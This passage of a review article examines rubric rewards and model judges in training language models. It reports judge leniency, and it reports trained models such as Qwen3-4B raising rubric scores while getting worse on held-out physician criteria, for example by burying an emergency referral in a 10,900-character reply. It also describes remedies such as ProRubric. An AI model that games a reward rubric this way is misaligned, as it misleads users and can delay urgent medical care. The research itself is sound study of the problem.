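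With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of counted progress that was actually the judge's error rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The checkers are also models, but they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agreed with one another.

The researchers then sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit into three groups. In 36%, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion, as the loose judge did above. In 35%, it treated something the answer only implied as stated. In 29%, it accepted an answer that was on the right general topic but didn't make the required point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about one-seventh as often.

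Judges can also be too strict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three model judges with three experts per item on 100 samples. When the experts said that an answer failed a criterion, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they were stricter than the experts about when an answer met one. The judges' majority vote on which of two answers was better overall matched the experts' 69% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.30. A judge that is too strict withholds reward from good answers, which may slow training but is less likely than leniency to teach the model a bad habit.

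### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A rubric reward can also mislead when the judge applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model's answers with the rubric but the untrained model's answers without it. The trained model had improved on completeness and declined on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance, which the rubrics covered less well.

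*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger drop. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in verbose text.

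A model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria, so the scores don't directly measure what clinicians thought. But the same judge gave both scores, so its leniency can't easily explain why one rose and the other fell. The result also depends on the field, since in blind comparisons without a rubric, two judges from different companies preferred the untrained model's medical answers, disagreed about science, and preferred the trained model's creative writing almost every time.

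The researchers trace the medical result to the weighted sum. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and two of them are vital, an answer that meets only the other eight still scores 0.8. A model can make up for a missing decision with easy advice about rest and fluids. To test this before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases. Naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

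Their remedy, ProRubric, puts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets everything in it. The answer above scores 0 if each of two groups contains one of the vital criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels its credit. Grouping the original criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the question-specific ones, better than the weighted sum on both, but the untrained model's short, cautious answers still did best on the physicians' criteria.

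Other researchers change the training. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores on some qualities fell as the total score rose. They compare answers separately on each quality, so that a quality with many criteria can't dominate, and use overall preferences to find qualities that the rubric lacks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger one to detect the problem, and leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in the rubric before training starts.

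### Should human criteria stay fixed?

Siro and colleagues propose that human and model rubrics "co-evolve", with human judgement remaining central. Chen and colleagues see the field moving in this direction, from fixed lists toward rubrics that change with the models they evaluate, sometimes during the models' training.

The main argument against revising the criteria as the model changes is accountability. The physicians' criteria revealed the decline in medical answers because they were not used in training. If they had changed along with the model, its score might have kept rising. The human criteria in RubricBench are similarly independent of the answers. Changing the criteria also makes it hard to compare this year's model with last year's.

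Rubrics also need revising because nobody can list every fault in advance. EvalGen's participants discovered some of their criteria only by reading bad outputs, and the dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study added criteria after reading harmful advice. ProRubric includes failure clauses because ordinary criteria did not forbid some of the things that trained models learned to do. If the rubric never changes, a model has time to learn behavior that it fails to penalize.

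Whether a revision is justified depends mainly on the reason for it. Adding a requirement after a new kind of failure makes the standard more demanding, but relaxing one because models rarely meet it, or because model judges disagree about it, can excuse the failure. The hardest revision to judge is one a person makes because a model's answer made them notice something they had missed. In chess, the result of a game can confirm that a new idea is good. Criteria have no such test, so the only check is the judgement of other people who did not see the model's argument.

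A reasonable compromise is to keep the criteria fixed during a training run or comparison, and let people revise them afterwards if they state their reasons. They would then need to regrade some of the old outputs, as Shankar and colleagues suggest, and keep some criteria out of training. This takes more human time, which model judges were meant to save.

Siro and colleagues did not test co-evolution, since none of their rubrics changed in response to people or models. In the closest evidence available, revising criteria improved agreement with people when the method used human scores, as in HD-Eval, but not when it used only the judges' disagreements.
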